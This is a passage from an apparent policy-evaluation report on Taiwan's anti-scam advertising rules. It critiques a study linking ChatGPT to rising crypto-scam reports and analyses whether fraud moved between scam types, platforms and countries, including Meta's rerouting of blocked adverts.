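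Evaluators can run the same test across places by pretending that each comparison country had introduced the rule. With 19 comparison countries, the country that did introduce it would show the biggest fall by chance about one time in 20. With only two, that would happen one time in three, so the test can't distinguish an effective rule from luck.

### Chainabuse and the release of ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applies the equation above to scam reports, using the public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 in place of a rule. Its main scam data came from Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency scams. The paper describes 281,115 reports from January 2021 to 10 October 2023, counted by week.

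Luu and Samuel estimate that reports started at about 529 a week and rose by about 4 each week, reaching about 950 by the release. Reports then jumped by 722 a week (95 per cent interval 416 to 1,028), or 76 per cent. After that, the weekly increase was about 10 reports larger than before. They conclude that the figures support a link between generative AI and cybercrime, but warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution".

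The estimates are less certain than they first appear. Errors in consecutive weeks had a correlation of about 0.65, so the 145 weeks held only about as much information as 31 independent ones. When Luu and Samuel allowed for this and for the price of bitcoin, the estimated jump was 700, but its interval widened to between 58 and 1,342, and the increase in growth afterwards was no longer distinguishable from zero. The model also seems to have left out some 117,000 of the stated total of reports, because the fitted values in an ordinary least squares regression have the same sum as the data, and theirs add up to only about 164,000.

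A sudden jump also doesn't fit ChatGPT as the cause. A scammer who began using ChatGPT on its first day still had to find victims, win their trust and take their money, and the victims then had to notice and report it. According to the FBI's *2023 Cryptocurrency Fraud Report*, scammers build trust "for weeks and months" before they mention an investment. If ChatGPT drove the rise, the trend should have steepened over the following year, but that part of the result disappeared after the correction.

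Chainabuse opened partway through the study, on 18 May 2022, according to *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022), a press release from TRM Labs, the blockchain analysis company that runs the site. About 72 of the study's 100 "before" weeks therefore predate the website. The crypto news site AlexaBlockchain reported that Chainabuse went live with hundreds of reports, but the fitted line implies roughly 49,000 dated before the launch. Those presumably came from other databases or from people reporting old scams.

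Reports also arrived in bulk. TRM Labs' guide for software developers, *Welcome to the Chainabuse API*, says that users can file reports in batches and that security firms report as well as victims. *Chainabuse Powered by TRM Labs Creates an Additional Trust Layer* (2023), an announcement from the blockchain network MultiversX, gives a total of over 350,000 reports by April 2023. That averages about 7,600 a week since the launch, more than four times the level Luu and Samuel estimate just after ChatGPT's release.

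An older website, BitcoinAbuse, started sending its users to Chainabuse in June 2023. Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024), in *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds*, collected BitcoinAbuse's reports, and their figures imply that it had been receiving about 630 a week that year. If all those people moved to Chainabuse, the switch alone would have added about 20 reports a week to the estimated growth after ChatGPT's release, twice the extra growth in the study. It would not explain the jump, which came six months earlier. (Anyone who studied BitcoinAbuse by itself would have found scam reports falling by nearly 100 per cent that June.)

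The jump could have happened without ChatGPT. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) puts creditors' claims at $8.7 billion. A collapse of that size could have sent many people to a website for reporting crypto losses and given fake recovery services many desperate victims to target.

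To test the idea, suppose that ChatGPT had no effect whatever. Chainabuse receives a constant 648 reports a week, plus growth of 14.4 a week from its launch in May 2022, plus 590 extra a week from FTX's bankruptcy onwards. Fitting the study's equation to that invented series, with the break at ChatGPT's release, gives almost the same answer as the study:

| | Luu and Samuel | Invented series with no ChatGPT effect |
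|---|---|---|
| Reports a week at the start | 529 | 529 |
| Weekly growth before the release | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Jump at the release | 722 | 725 |
| Extra weekly growth after the release | 10.2 | 10.5 |

Nobody has shown that FTX's bankruptcy added 590 reports a week, and such a surge might well fade, but the published coefficients can't rule out that it did. The weekly data probably could, because they would show whether reports rose in the second week of November or in December, and whether growth began at the website's launch. Testing placebo dates in May and mid-November would be a quick check.

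Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would strengthen the design, but bitcoin's price is the only outside comparison they use. American complaints can serve as a rough control. Reports to the FTC in which the victim paid with cryptocurrency fell 10 per cent, from 52,978 in 2022 to 47,537 in 2023, using the figures first published for each year. Chainabuse's weekly reports more than doubled between the same years on the study's fitted line. The FBI recorded a 45 per cent rise in cryptocurrency losses in 2023, to $5.6 billion, but losses can rise without more scams if scammers take more from each victim. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both agencies receive reports mainly from Americans while Chainabuse is open to everyone, but it is evidence against a sudden worldwide rise of three-quarters in the number of scams.

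The study's second dataset, of internet addresses that administrators reported as malicious, also shows a jump, this one of about 24 per cent. The data run from January 2022 to October 2023, so their only December came immediately after ChatGPT's release. A normal year-end surge in attacks would therefore look the same as an effect of ChatGPT.

### What Taiwan's figures can support

Taiwan's police dashboard starts just after the act came into force, so there is no earlier trend to project and no way to estimate b0 or b1 for the act. Chainabuse has data from the "before" period, but it is mostly unreliable.

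The dashboard includes four months before the platform duties of 30 November 2024. Even if monthly reports varied around a straight trend by only 500, a projection from those four months to June 2026 would have a margin of about ±9,000, more than the fall of about 6,800 in reports between November 2024 and June 2026. A projection from the nine months before the first fine in May 2025 would have a margin of about ±2,300, but those months already include any effects of the act and the duties, so it could show only whether fraud fell faster once fines began.

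The older crime records go back further, but they end at the redefinition of September 2024. According to New Taipei's police, recorded fraud nationwide rose from 24,724 cases in 2021 to 29,509 in 2022, then by 28 per cent to 37,823 in 2023. If fraud would have kept growing at that rate without the measures, the fall on the dashboard understates what they achieved. The table shows what the 43 per cent fall between August 2024 and July 2026 would mean under different assumptions.

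| Assumed trend without the measures | Reports expected in July 2026 | Fall against that trend |
|---|---|---|
| Up 28% a year | 31,400 | 64% |
| Flat | 19,590 | 43% |
| Down 15% a year | 14,300 | 22% |
| Down 25% a year | 11,300 | 1% |

If the measures achieved nothing, fraud must have fallen by about a quarter a year on its own, right after several years of growth. That seems unlikely, though some decline without the measures would not be surprising. Fraud records in New Taipei rose steeply in the summer of 2024, and if fraud itself was rising, the dashboard may have started near a peak.

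The table tests all the measures together. The effect of the act alone should be judged against a Taiwan that kept the national anti-fraud plans the government had been running since June 2022. In the first eight months, authorities blocked about 38 million scam texts and stopped NT$3.74 billion (US$116 million) in payments to scammers, according to Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan (2025). Recorded fraud still rose by 28 per cent the following year.

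The advert scan provides even less evidence. The digital ministry has published only three data points for each kind of advert, two of them from after the platform duties began. Three points are too few to estimate four coefficients, so they can't show whether the count was already falling before the act or whether it fell faster afterwards.

The ministry could probably settle this with data it already has. It has been running the scan since December 2023, which would give about 34 weekly counts before the act and about 52 before the platform duties. The National Police Agency found 102,938 investment scam adverts in the first eight months of 2024, and a monthly version of that count would provide a second series to compare with the ministry's.

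| Claim | Data that would test it | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| The act reduced reported scams | Monthly reports, on the dashboard's definition, from August 2022 or earlier | National Police Agency |
| The platform duties reduced scam adverts | Weekly scan results since December 2023, with the number of adverts scanned | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| The advertising rules caused the fall, and not the measures on banks and phones | Monthly reports by how the scammer first reached the victim | National Police Agency |
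| AI-enabled adverts fell as fast as others | The weekly share of flagged adverts that use a generated face or voice | Ministry of Digital Affairs |

The third item almost certainly exists, at least in part, because the police published a breakdown of how investment scammers reached their victims in July 2024, the last month before the act. The platform duties apply only to the largest platforms, so scam adverts on smaller ones could show what would have happened without the duties. An evaluator would first have to check that the scammers had not moved there.

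## Fifth check: whether the fraud moved

Reports of investment scams to Taiwan's police fell by 83 per cent between August 2024 and July 2026, while losses to fake online shops rose by 733 per cent. Taiwan's cabinet announced both figures on the same day, according to 魯. Gangs that can no longer advertise fake trading platforms may have switched to selling nonexistent game consoles online. But the two trends may be unrelated, because some type of fraud is nearly always rising, regardless of government policy.

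### Six forms of displacement

Criminologists usually list six forms of displacement, one of which is a change of place. They drew up the list for burglary and street crime, so for fraud, "place" has to include channels as well as towns and countries.

| Form | Example in fraud |
|---|---|
| Place | A gang that can no longer buy adverts puts the same offer in ordinary posts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. |
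| Time | Scammers pause while a platform is checking accounts and start again when the checks relax. |
| Target | A gang that used to go after people with savings goes after students instead. |
| Method | Instead of writing as strangers, scammers hijack somebody's account on Line, Taiwan's main messaging app, and write to that person's friends. |
| Type of offence | Instead of talking victims into a transfer, a gang sends a link that steals their card details and spends the money itself. |
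| Offender | Prosecutors shut down a marketing firm that places scam adverts, and another firm takes on its clients. |

Replacing one offender with another belongs on this list because the victims lose just as much, even though the people the police stopped have stopped committing fraud.

One switch often combines several forms of displacement. Police in Hsinchu describe gangs that pose as real shops on Threads and Instagram and offer popular game consoles (羅, 2026, *竹市7月詐欺財損創竹市打詐儀表板統計新低 降幅均優於全國平均*). The scammers move buyers to a messaging app and send them a link to a fake shopping site. They then claim that the order has frozen the seller's account, and tell the buyer to "verify" their identity and prove they have funds by transferring money. Young people are the most frequent victims. If these gangs used to run investment adverts, they have changed their channel, method and targets.

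Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, suggest defining an online place by its location, state and function. Under that definition, an advert slot on Facebook and a post on Threads would probably be different places even though Meta runs both, because one is for paying advertisers and the other is open to anyone with an account. The distinction matters in Taiwan, where the verification rule does not cover free posts.

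### Why scammers switch and why many do not

In one theory of displacement, some people are set on committing crime, so closing one opportunity sends them to another and the total stays roughly the same. Organised fraud fits this theory better than most crime does. A scam centre has rent to pay, managers and trained staff, so its owners are unlikely to shut it down because Facebook has started checking advertisers' identity papers.

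The rival theory is that criminals weigh effort, risk and reward, usually quickly and with poor information. Switching means finding new targets, learning new skills and accepting risks they can't judge well. The alternative is also likely to pay less, or they would probably be doing it already. In interviews from the 1980s, only 43 per cent of a group of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took being stopped as bad luck and gave up for the day.

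This theory also explains diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, in which crime falls where the measure did not apply. Offenders may overestimate how far a measure reaches, or decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the trouble. Fraud can also fall more widely because different scams use the same accounts and equipment. If a bank freezes an account after one victim of an investment scam complains, the gang can't use that account for its shopping scams either.

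Displacement can also leave people better off. If a gang switches from a scam that costs each victim their life savings to one that costs them the price of a concert ticket, the fraud has moved, but most people would call that an improvement.

### The evidence from ordinary crime

The best-known review is Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the criminal. Better locks and street lighting are examples, and advertiser verification works on the same principle. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion, and these contained 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and of diffusion in 27 per cent. Where crime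 did move, the displaced crime usually offset only part of the gain.

The percentages are less precise than they look. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had weak designs, and a few claimed to find one or the other without giving any data. Small studies can also miss real displacement, so 26 per cent may be too low. The figure for diffusion may be too low for the same reason.

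Later reviews also found that displacement was uncommon, both after police crackdowns on small areas and after measures that applied to whole towns or large districts. For the larger areas, the combined studies showed a clear fall in crime where the measures applied and no significant displacement or diffusion.

The reviews are good evidence against assuming that all crime moves, but they can't show how much fraud does. Most of the studies looked for crime moving to nearby streets, often for only a short time after the measure began, and few looked for changes in method or type of offence. Distance discourages burglars from moving because they tend to work in areas they know, but it doesn't stop a scammer in Cambodia from switching between adverts, text messages and dating apps to reach a victim in Taipei.

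### Takedowns of forums and illegal markets

Studies of website takedowns are a closer comparison for fraud, since offenders can move to a new site without travelling. In *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson studied Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment of individuals. In August 2022 a Canadian activist the members had targeted launched a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum. Cloudflare, which had protected the site from attacks meant to knock it offline, withdrew 12 days later. Other companies followed, including some of the few networks that carry most of the world's internet traffic. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in October.

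Vu and colleagues had copies of the forum's 10.1 million posts. They also collected posts from its largest competitor and from the forum's groups on the messaging app Telegram to see where members went. Some of the activity moved to Telegram while the forum was down. When the campaigners lost interest, users quickly returned, but active users, posts and traffic settled at about half their earlier level. About 87 per cent of the casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

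If fraud works the same way, advertising rules would mainly drive out part-time scammers and leave the organised gangs, who probably take most of the money. A fall in the number of scams would then overstate the fall in losses. But in Taiwan, losses have fallen faster than reports. The comparison with a harassment forum also has limits, because its members took part for entertainment, while scammers do it for a living.

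Illegal markets, including those where scammers buy data and tools, also tend to recover after a shutdown, according to earlier research summarised by Vu and colleagues. When the FBI closed websites that sell attacks on other websites, the number of attacks fell significantly, but the market recovered rapidly. After it shut down Silk Road, an online drug market, the trade split among several smaller ones. The seizure of RaidForums, where criminals traded stolen data, led to at least three successors. Vu and colleagues conclude that acting against service providers one by one is unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities also arrest or deter the people who run them.

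The cases suggest that displacement is more common online than on the street, but rarely complete. They also show that the result depends heavily on when someone measures it. For example, an evaluator who counted Kiwi Farms' posts in late September 2022 would have found almost none.

### Whether AI makes switching cheaper

Offenders often keep to one kind of fraud because switching takes effort, and generative AI reduces that effort. A gang that wants to move from fake trading platforms to fake shops needs product photos, a sales page, a new script and somebody to answer customers at all hours. Software can now provide nearly all of this in an afternoon. In June 2026 Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau described fraud as increasingly modular, realistic and cross-border, according to 黃. A gang with a modular operation can change what it pretends to offer without rebuilding the rest.

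In an invented example, a gang takes NT$1 million a month from victims through adverts, and a new rule cuts that to NT$300,000. Phone scams would bring in NT$600,000 a month, but new callers, scripts and numbers would cost NT$400,000 more than the adverts did. That would leave the gang with NT$200,000, so it stays with adverts. If AI cuts the extra cost to NT$100,000, phone scams leave NT$500,000 and the gang switches. Its victims then lose NT$600,000 a month, twice as much as if it had stayed with adverts but still NT$400,000 less than before the rule.

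Even with AI, a gang needs phone numbers, verified platform accounts, bank accounts to receive the money and, in Taiwan, sometimes a person to collect cash from the victim. Rules that make these scarce should hold up better against AI than rules that catch a particular kind of text or picture.

Taiwan's figures are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that AI has made switching between scams almost effortless. If it had, other scams should have risen by about as much as investment scams fell, keeping the total level. Instead, total reports and losses both fell steeply in two years when generative AI improved greatly, though these figures would miss gangs that switched to victims in other countries. A weaker version of the argument fits better. Shopping scams, which need many cheap pages and posts, rose, while scams in which a fake romantic partner recommends an investment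 fell by 40 per cent, according to 魯.

None of the online takedowns can test the argument, because they all began before ChatGPT's release and the Kiwi Farms data end in December 2022, a month after it. A proper test would compare how quickly scams recover from similar measures taken before and after that release.

### The weighted displacement quotient

The weighted displacement quotient measures how much of a fall reappeared somewhere else. It needs three series. A is the fraud that the measure targeted, B is the fraud to which scammers might have moved, and C is a control:

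*quotient = (B after ÷ C after − B before ÷ C before) ÷ (A after ÷ C after − A before ÷ C before)*

Suppose advert scams fall from 1,000 to 500 after a rule, phone scams rise from 1,000 to 1,200, and a control series stays at 2,000. Relative to the control series, phone scams change by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and advert scams by 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Dividing the first change by the second gives a quotient of −0.4, which means 40 phone scams appeared for every 100 advert scams that disappeared. The rule therefore prevented 300 scams and moved 200.

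| Quotient | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Fraud fell by more in B than in the targeted category. |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion of benefits: B also fell, but by less. |
| 0 | No sign of displacement or diffusion. |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement offset part of the fall. |
| −1 | Displacement offset the whole fall. |
| Below −1 | More fraud appeared in B than disappeared from A. |

These readings apply only if A fell relative to the control. If A rose, the signs reverse, so a rise in B looks like diffusion. If A barely changed, the quotient means very little. For example, if A and B are the same size, a 2 per cent fall in A and a chance 4 per cent rise in B give a quotient of −2.

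Changes in the control can affect the result as much as changes in the fraud. If the control in the example had fallen from 2,000 to 1,800, the quotient would be −0.75 with the same numbers of advert and phone scams. A falling control suggests that both kinds of scam would have fallen anyway, so the fall in advert scams counts for less and the rise in phone scams counts for more.

Choosing the wrong B is easier to do and harder to notice. If the scammers in the example had moved to text messages, an evaluator who looked only at phone calls would get a quotient of about 0 and report that the rule had prevented every scam. An evaluator who chose a type of fraud that was growing anyway would find displacement that never happened. Police statistics include a dozen or so types of fraud, and at least one will usually have risen, so anyone who chooses B after seeing the results can nearly always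 find apparent displacement. It is safer to choose B beforehand, based on which scams use the same staff, accounts and channels.

### Investment and shopping scams in New Taipei

In the first half of 2025, the New Taipei City Police Department recorded 7,426 investment frauds and 2,791 cases of fake online shopping. In the first half of 2026, it recorded 3,917 and 4,343. Both periods come after the recording change of September 2024, so the figures are comparable. Investment fraud fell by 3,509 cases, and an increase of 1,552 in fake online shopping offset 44 per cent of that fall.

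Without a control, the quotient is simply −1,552 ÷ 3,509, or −0.44. That calculation assumes that neither type would have changed without the measures. The only ready-made alternative is the rest of the city's recorded fraud, which fell from 7,295 cases to 5,735:

| Where the fraud might have moved | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Quotient, no control | Quotient, other fraud as control |
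|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake online shopping | 2,791 | 4,343 | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Fake online shopping and general shopping fraud | 4,836 | 5,776 | −0.27 | −1.03 |
| All fraud except investment fraud | 12,131 | 11,511 | +0.18 | None left to use |

Depending on how they are analyzed, the same police records show that displacement more than offset the fall in the targeted fraud, that it offset about a quarter of the fall, or that other fraud fell too.

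The figures with a control are the least believable. They use other fraud, which fell by 21 per cent, as the control, and so assume that investment and shopping fraud would have fallen by as much without any measures. That assumption is probably wrong, because the new laws also covered these other frauds, as they did Kaohsiung's romance scams. If some of those scammers also moved into fake shops, the control has a second flaw. Other Taiwanese cities can't serve as controls either, because the laws are national. Without a clean control, −0.44 describes how the two counts changed but can't show that one change caused the other.

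The comparison also starts too late to show the law's first effects, since the platform duties began in November 2024. An earlier national comparison points the other way. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reports that between December 2024 and March 2025, investment scams fell from 186 a day to 90 (a drop of 52 per cent, not 48) and all other scams from 314 to 250. Without a control, the quotient is +0.67, which looks like diffusion of benefits, although the Lunar New Year holiday fell in those months and may have reduced reports of every kind. Still, the later change of sign is consistent with gangs needing time to build a new business, and it is a reason to distrust any claim of "no displacement" based on the first few months.

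Investment scammers know how to keep a victim talking for weeks and how to present invented profits. Those skills best suit romance scams that end in an investment, so fake shops may not be the most natural place for them to go. Between August 2024 and July 2026, cases of these romance scams fell by 40 per cent and losses by 46 per cent. They might have fallen further if no investment scammers had joined in, but the figures show no sign of a large move into them.

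### Cases that changed category

Cases can also move between categories because officers file them differently. New Taipei's police file dishonest sales as either fake online shopping or general shopping fraud. Fake online shopping cases rose by 1,552, while general shopping fraud cases fell by 612, from 2,045 to 1,433. If the whole fall came from officers filing general cases as online ones, it would explain about two-fifths of the rise.

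The obvious remedy is to add the two shopping categories together, as New Taipei's police did in their analysis of 2024. Combined shopping fraud rose by 940 cases, or 19 per cent, which offsets 27 per cent of the fall in investment fraud. Its share of all recorded fraud rose from 25 to 37 per cent. Relabelling within the shopping categories may therefore have exaggerated the shift, but it doesn't account for all of it.

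The shopping scams themselves have also changed, which is a harder problem. Before Taiwan's local elections in November 2026, scammers offered free campaign souvenirs online. *免費送競選小物竟是詐騙陷阱！單月87件、財損高達1911萬* (張, 2026) describes a teacher in Kaohsiung who thought she was paying NT$40 (just over one US dollar) for postage. The seller claimed that his account was frozen with his family's living money in it. A fake bank employee then talked her through "verifying" her accounts, and she lost NT$1.39 million in 32 transfers within six hours. The police counted 87 such cases in one month, with losses of NT$19.11 million, or about NT$220,000 each.

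Taiwanese police have long known this script from fake-buyer scams. The criminal poses as a buyer, tells a seller that something is wrong with her account on a sales platform, and sends a link to fake customer service, which persuades her to "verify" the account by moving money. Reports of these scams and losses from them both fell by 84 per cent between August 2024 and July 2026. Some of the gangs may have kept the script and started posing as sellers instead. An officer could reasonably record the new version as a shopping scam because it began with shopping, even though the victim sent the money in the same way as before. In that case, the rise in shopping scams would be displacement from fake-buyer scams, and the fall in investment scams would have little to do with it.

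### Counting money instead of cases

The shift from investment to shopping scams is small in money terms. *台灣人7天被騙超過18億 前3名一覽「詐騙話術大揭密」* (黃, 2025) reports that, in one week of March 2025, the police dashboard showed 670 investment scams costing NT$1.067 billion, or about NT$1.6 million each, and 548 shopping scams costing NT$19.4 million, or about NT$35,000 each. Taipei Times figures for October 2025 also work out at about NT$1.6 million per investment case.

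At those averages, 3,509 fewer investment frauds in New Taipei saved victims about NT$5.6 billion (US$175 million), while 1,552 more fake shopping cases cost victims about NT$54 million. The rise in fake shopping cases offsets 44 per cent of the fall in investment fraud cases but only about 1 per cent of the fall in losses.

Shopping losses rose by 733 per cent over two years while reports rose by only 56 per cent, so the average loss must have grown more than fivefold, and the March 2025 averages are out of date. The cabinet put shopping scams at about 9 per cent of all losses, or roughly NT$360 million a month. The June 2026 shares in 三立新聞網 imply about 3,300 reports a month, which gives an average loss of around NT$110,000. The average loss to an investment scam has meanwhile fallen to roughly NT$700,000. Using the old averages for 2025 and the new ones for 2026 raises the offset in New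 Taipei from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. The offset is about the same nationally, where shopping losses rose by some NT$320 million a month and investment losses fell by about NT$7.5 billion.

The 733 per cent rise in shopping-scam losses therefore offset about a twenty-third of the fall in investment-scam losses. The percentage is so large because shopping losses started at only about NT$44 million a month.

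The new average also supports the idea that fake-buyer gangs moved into shopping scams. In March 2025, victims lost about NT$132,000 per fake-buyer case, much closer to today's shopping-scam average than to the NT$35,000 average at the time. Fake-buyer scams were then costing victims about NT$240 million a month, so an 84 per cent fall from at least that level would be large enough to account for well over half of the increase in shopping losses. The match is only in size, but it is closer than the match for investment scams.

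Measuring only the money lost also misses some of the harm. Shopping scams hit far more people than investment scams, and losing NT$35,000 can hurt a student more than losing ten times as much hurts a wealthy investor. The cabinet also pointed out that small farmers and shops lose customers when scammers use their names, though police figures don't count them as victims. An evaluator should publish the offset in both number of cases and money lost, because either figure alone would hide part of the effect.

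### From adverts to posts and private messages

In December 2025 Meta warned that scammers in Taiwan were moving from adverts to private messages, in which they pose as people the victim knows, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* (the body of the article gives the correct figure, 7.8 million). Meta gave no figures for the size of the move, and it has an interest in making the claim because it implies that its advert controls work.

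Figures from the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau support part of this. Reports of phishing links doubled from 253 in August 2025 to 505 in August 2026, and losses rose from NT$13 million to NT$55 million. Many of the links arrive in messages posing as notices about parking charges or expiring phone company points, and steal card details. The bureau also described scammers who take over Line accounts and ask the owner's friends for money. But total reports fell by 3,049 between the same two months, so the 252 extra phishing reports offset only about 8 per cent of the fall in other reports.

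The better-documented move is from paid adverts to free posts, often on the same company's platforms. King of Computer Media cites interior ministry figures that link Meta's platforms to 14,073 fraud cases between January and April 2026, 84 per cent of the total. That total must cover only some cases, probably those in which the police identified a platform. It implies about 16,700 cases in four months, but the police received nearly 14,000 reports in April alone. Meta's platforms still accounted for most of the counted cases after the digital ministry's scan had found a 99 per cent fall in investment adverts. Scammers lured buyers with cheap farm produce and fan merchandise on Threads, where Meta has suspended more than 7,900 users since June 2026.

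Scammers then move buyers to private messaging apps to avoid monitoring, according to the National Immigration Agency's public notice *Online Shopping Scams Rise Again*. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has responded by asking platforms to show warnings when users receive suspicious private messages, friend requests or links.

Blocking a whole platform raises the same question. Taiwan cut off access to the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu on 4 December 2025, and by July 2026 fraud cases on it had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, according to 魯. A fall on a blocked platform is almost guaranteed. Showing whether Xiaohongshu's scammers moved to Threads, Instagram or Line would require a count of cases on those platforms, by type of scam.

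Some gangs may have paused during the crackdown and then resumed. Taiwan's financial regulator sent Google and Meta more reports of scam adverts in each quarter of 2026, with a total of 20,379 over nine months, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙通報激增2萬件！金管會：與台股熱絡有關* (2026). The regulator attributes the rise to a booming stock market, which attracts scammers, and to new software that finds more adverts. In November Taichung's police also reported a recent increase in investment scams, though total losses there were still well below the previous year's. Gangs returning after a pause would produce the same rise as newcomers attracted by the boom.

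Counts by category can't separate these explanations, but the police have better evidence. Victims' reports usually include the bank account that received the money, the phone number and the web address. If accounts or websites from old investment cases keep turning up in new shopping cases, the same gangs have switched. Even a modest number of matches would be stronger evidence of displacement than any quotient. Finding none would prove less, because gangs replace accounts quickly.

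## Fraud that moves to another country

Taiwan's police can match bank accounts from old investment cases against new shopping cases because both sets of victims report in Taiwan. If a gang switches from targeting people in Taipei to people in São Paulo, the police in Taiwan have no new reports to match. Police forces and survey agencies count victims in their own country, so their figures fall whether a scam moves abroad or stops.

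Fraud that moves abroad is also hard to detect in the countries it moves to. In internal documents reported by Reuters, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion in 2024, an estimate it has since called "rough and overly-inclusive". Such adverts in Taiwan were worth about $342 million a year. If verification pushed 29 per cent of that abroad, the share found in Meta's own test, about $99 million of advertising would have moved. That would raise the total elsewhere by 0.6 per cent, spread over many countries, which would be too small an increase to identify in any country's statistics.

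### How a blocked advert finds new viewers

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram can run one campaign in several countries, and Meta's algorithms decide how often to show it in each. A national verification rule doesn't cancel the campaign. When Meta introduced its first Thai rules, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) gave the advertisers concerned, including those with global campaigns, up to seven days to verify. Those who missed the deadline would be unable to deliver adverts to users in Thailand, but the notice put no limit on showing the same adverts elsewhere.

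Suppose a scammer spends $10,000 a week on one advert, split equally among four countries, and one of them starts blocking unverified advertisers. The advertising algorithm can spend the same $10,000 in the other three, raising the amount in each by a third, from $2,500 to about $3,333. The gangs that moved from fake trading platforms to fake shops had to build something new, but this scammer doesn't have to do anything and may not notice the change.

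The harm doesn't move in step with the money, though. An advert that uses a Taiwanese celebrity and runs only in Taiwan has nowhere else to go. Where a campaign does continue abroad, the same money may reach more people or find fewer victims. The share of the harm that reappears elsewhere is roughly:

*offset = m × r × h*

Here *m* is the share of blocked spending that came from campaigns also running in other countries, *r* is the share of that money the campaigns then spend elsewhere, and *h* is the harm each dollar does there relative to the harm it did in the country with the rule. With invented values:

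| Blocked adverts | m | r | h | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly local | 20% | 90% | 0.8 | 14% |
| Mixed | 60% | 90% | 0.8 | 43% |
| Mostly international | 90% | 90% | 1 | 81% |
| Mostly international, and other countries' victims lose more | 90% | 90% | 1.3 | 105% |

In the last row, the rule protects one country but leaves the world slightly worse off. This outcome is probably rare, because the algorithm was already spending each budget where it expected the best response, so money moved to other countries should usually get a slightly weaker response. But nobody outside Meta knows any of the three values.

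### What Meta's staff found

Meta's staff found that under Taiwan's rule, fraudulent adverts decreased there while the company's algorithms rerouted them to users in other markets, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management. In March 2025 they wrote that the revenue from blocked adverts "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well."

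In another internal analysis, Meta staff concluded that advertisers who had to verify in only one country would shift their harm to other countries, so Meta would mostly be relocating scams unless it enforced verification globally. Briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, included a similar conclusion and a warning that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too. Neither Reuters nor Stone, Meta's spokesman, could establish whether Zuckerberg received the notes.

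This is strong evidence that rerouting happens. Meta can see where every advert runs, which no outside researcher can, and its staff were recommending a measure its leadership did not want to pay for. They estimated that verifying everyone would cost roughly $2 billion and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue. Although the finding suits a company that resists national rules, staff wrote it for colleagues, as they did the 29 per cent figure.

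The Reuters report is much weaker evidence of how much harm moved. It says Meta recouped "much" of the lost revenue, which could mean half or nearly all. The published passages don't give the share of blocked views that reappeared, the countries that received them or the method of the experiments. The sentence about harm also seems to be inferred from the revenue, since Reuters describes no count of victims in the other countries.

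Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other, higher-impact tools. He denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and cited the 50 per cent fall in user reports of scams worldwide. He did not dispute the rerouting in his published comments. Scams could have fallen worldwide despite the rerouting if Meta was removing far more adverts than it was moving.

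### A reporter's test of the border

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tried to place adverts asking viewers whether they wanted a return of 10 per cent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 per cent a year. He bought access through agencies that resell accounts belonging to Meta's large Chinese advertising partners, and told the agencies he meant to break the rules. Each account cost $30 or less to set up.

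Meta's system asked the reporter to choose the countries where the adverts would run. Taiwan and Singapore were unavailable because they require verification. He chose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. The adverts began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. More than three dozen people got in touch, and he told them he was a reporter and the returns were too good to be true.

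The test confirms that an unverified advertiser could be barred from advertising in two countries and still be allowed to in dozens of others. It couldn't show rerouting, because Horwitz never had a Taiwanese audience to lose. A determined scammer might have reached Taiwanese users anyway, since consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers use AI tools to generate fake documents in case Meta asks for proof of identity.

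The adverts' appearance in India is more surprising. Barua (2025), in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*, had announced that anyone advertising securities or investments there would have to complete verification, with enforcement starting as early as 28 July 2025. Horwitz's adverts ran more than three months after that date. The rule may not cover cryptocurrency, Meta may not yet have applied it to those accounts, or Meta's system may not have recognised the adverts as investment adverts. A rule for one category of advert works only if somebody classifies adverts correctly, and scammers have an incentive to describe theirs as something else.

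### Where everyone had to verify by December 2026

Three places required platforms to verify every advertiser by late 2026:

| Place | Who must verify on Meta's platforms | From |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Every advertiser | November 2024 to January 2025, depending on the source |
| Singapore | Every advertiser | April 2025 |
| Thailand | Advertisers that Meta considered risky | October 2025 |
| Thailand | Every advertiser | 1 November 2026 |
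| India | Advertisers of securities and investments | July 2025 |
| Australia | Advertisers of financial services | By October 2025 |

The Singapore date comes from Social Media Today, and the Australian rule from PPC Land's *Meta expands advertiser verification for Thailand campaigns*. Other markets may also require verification of all advertisers, since Reuters wrote in December 2025 that "just a few markets, including Taiwan and Singapore" had mandated it.

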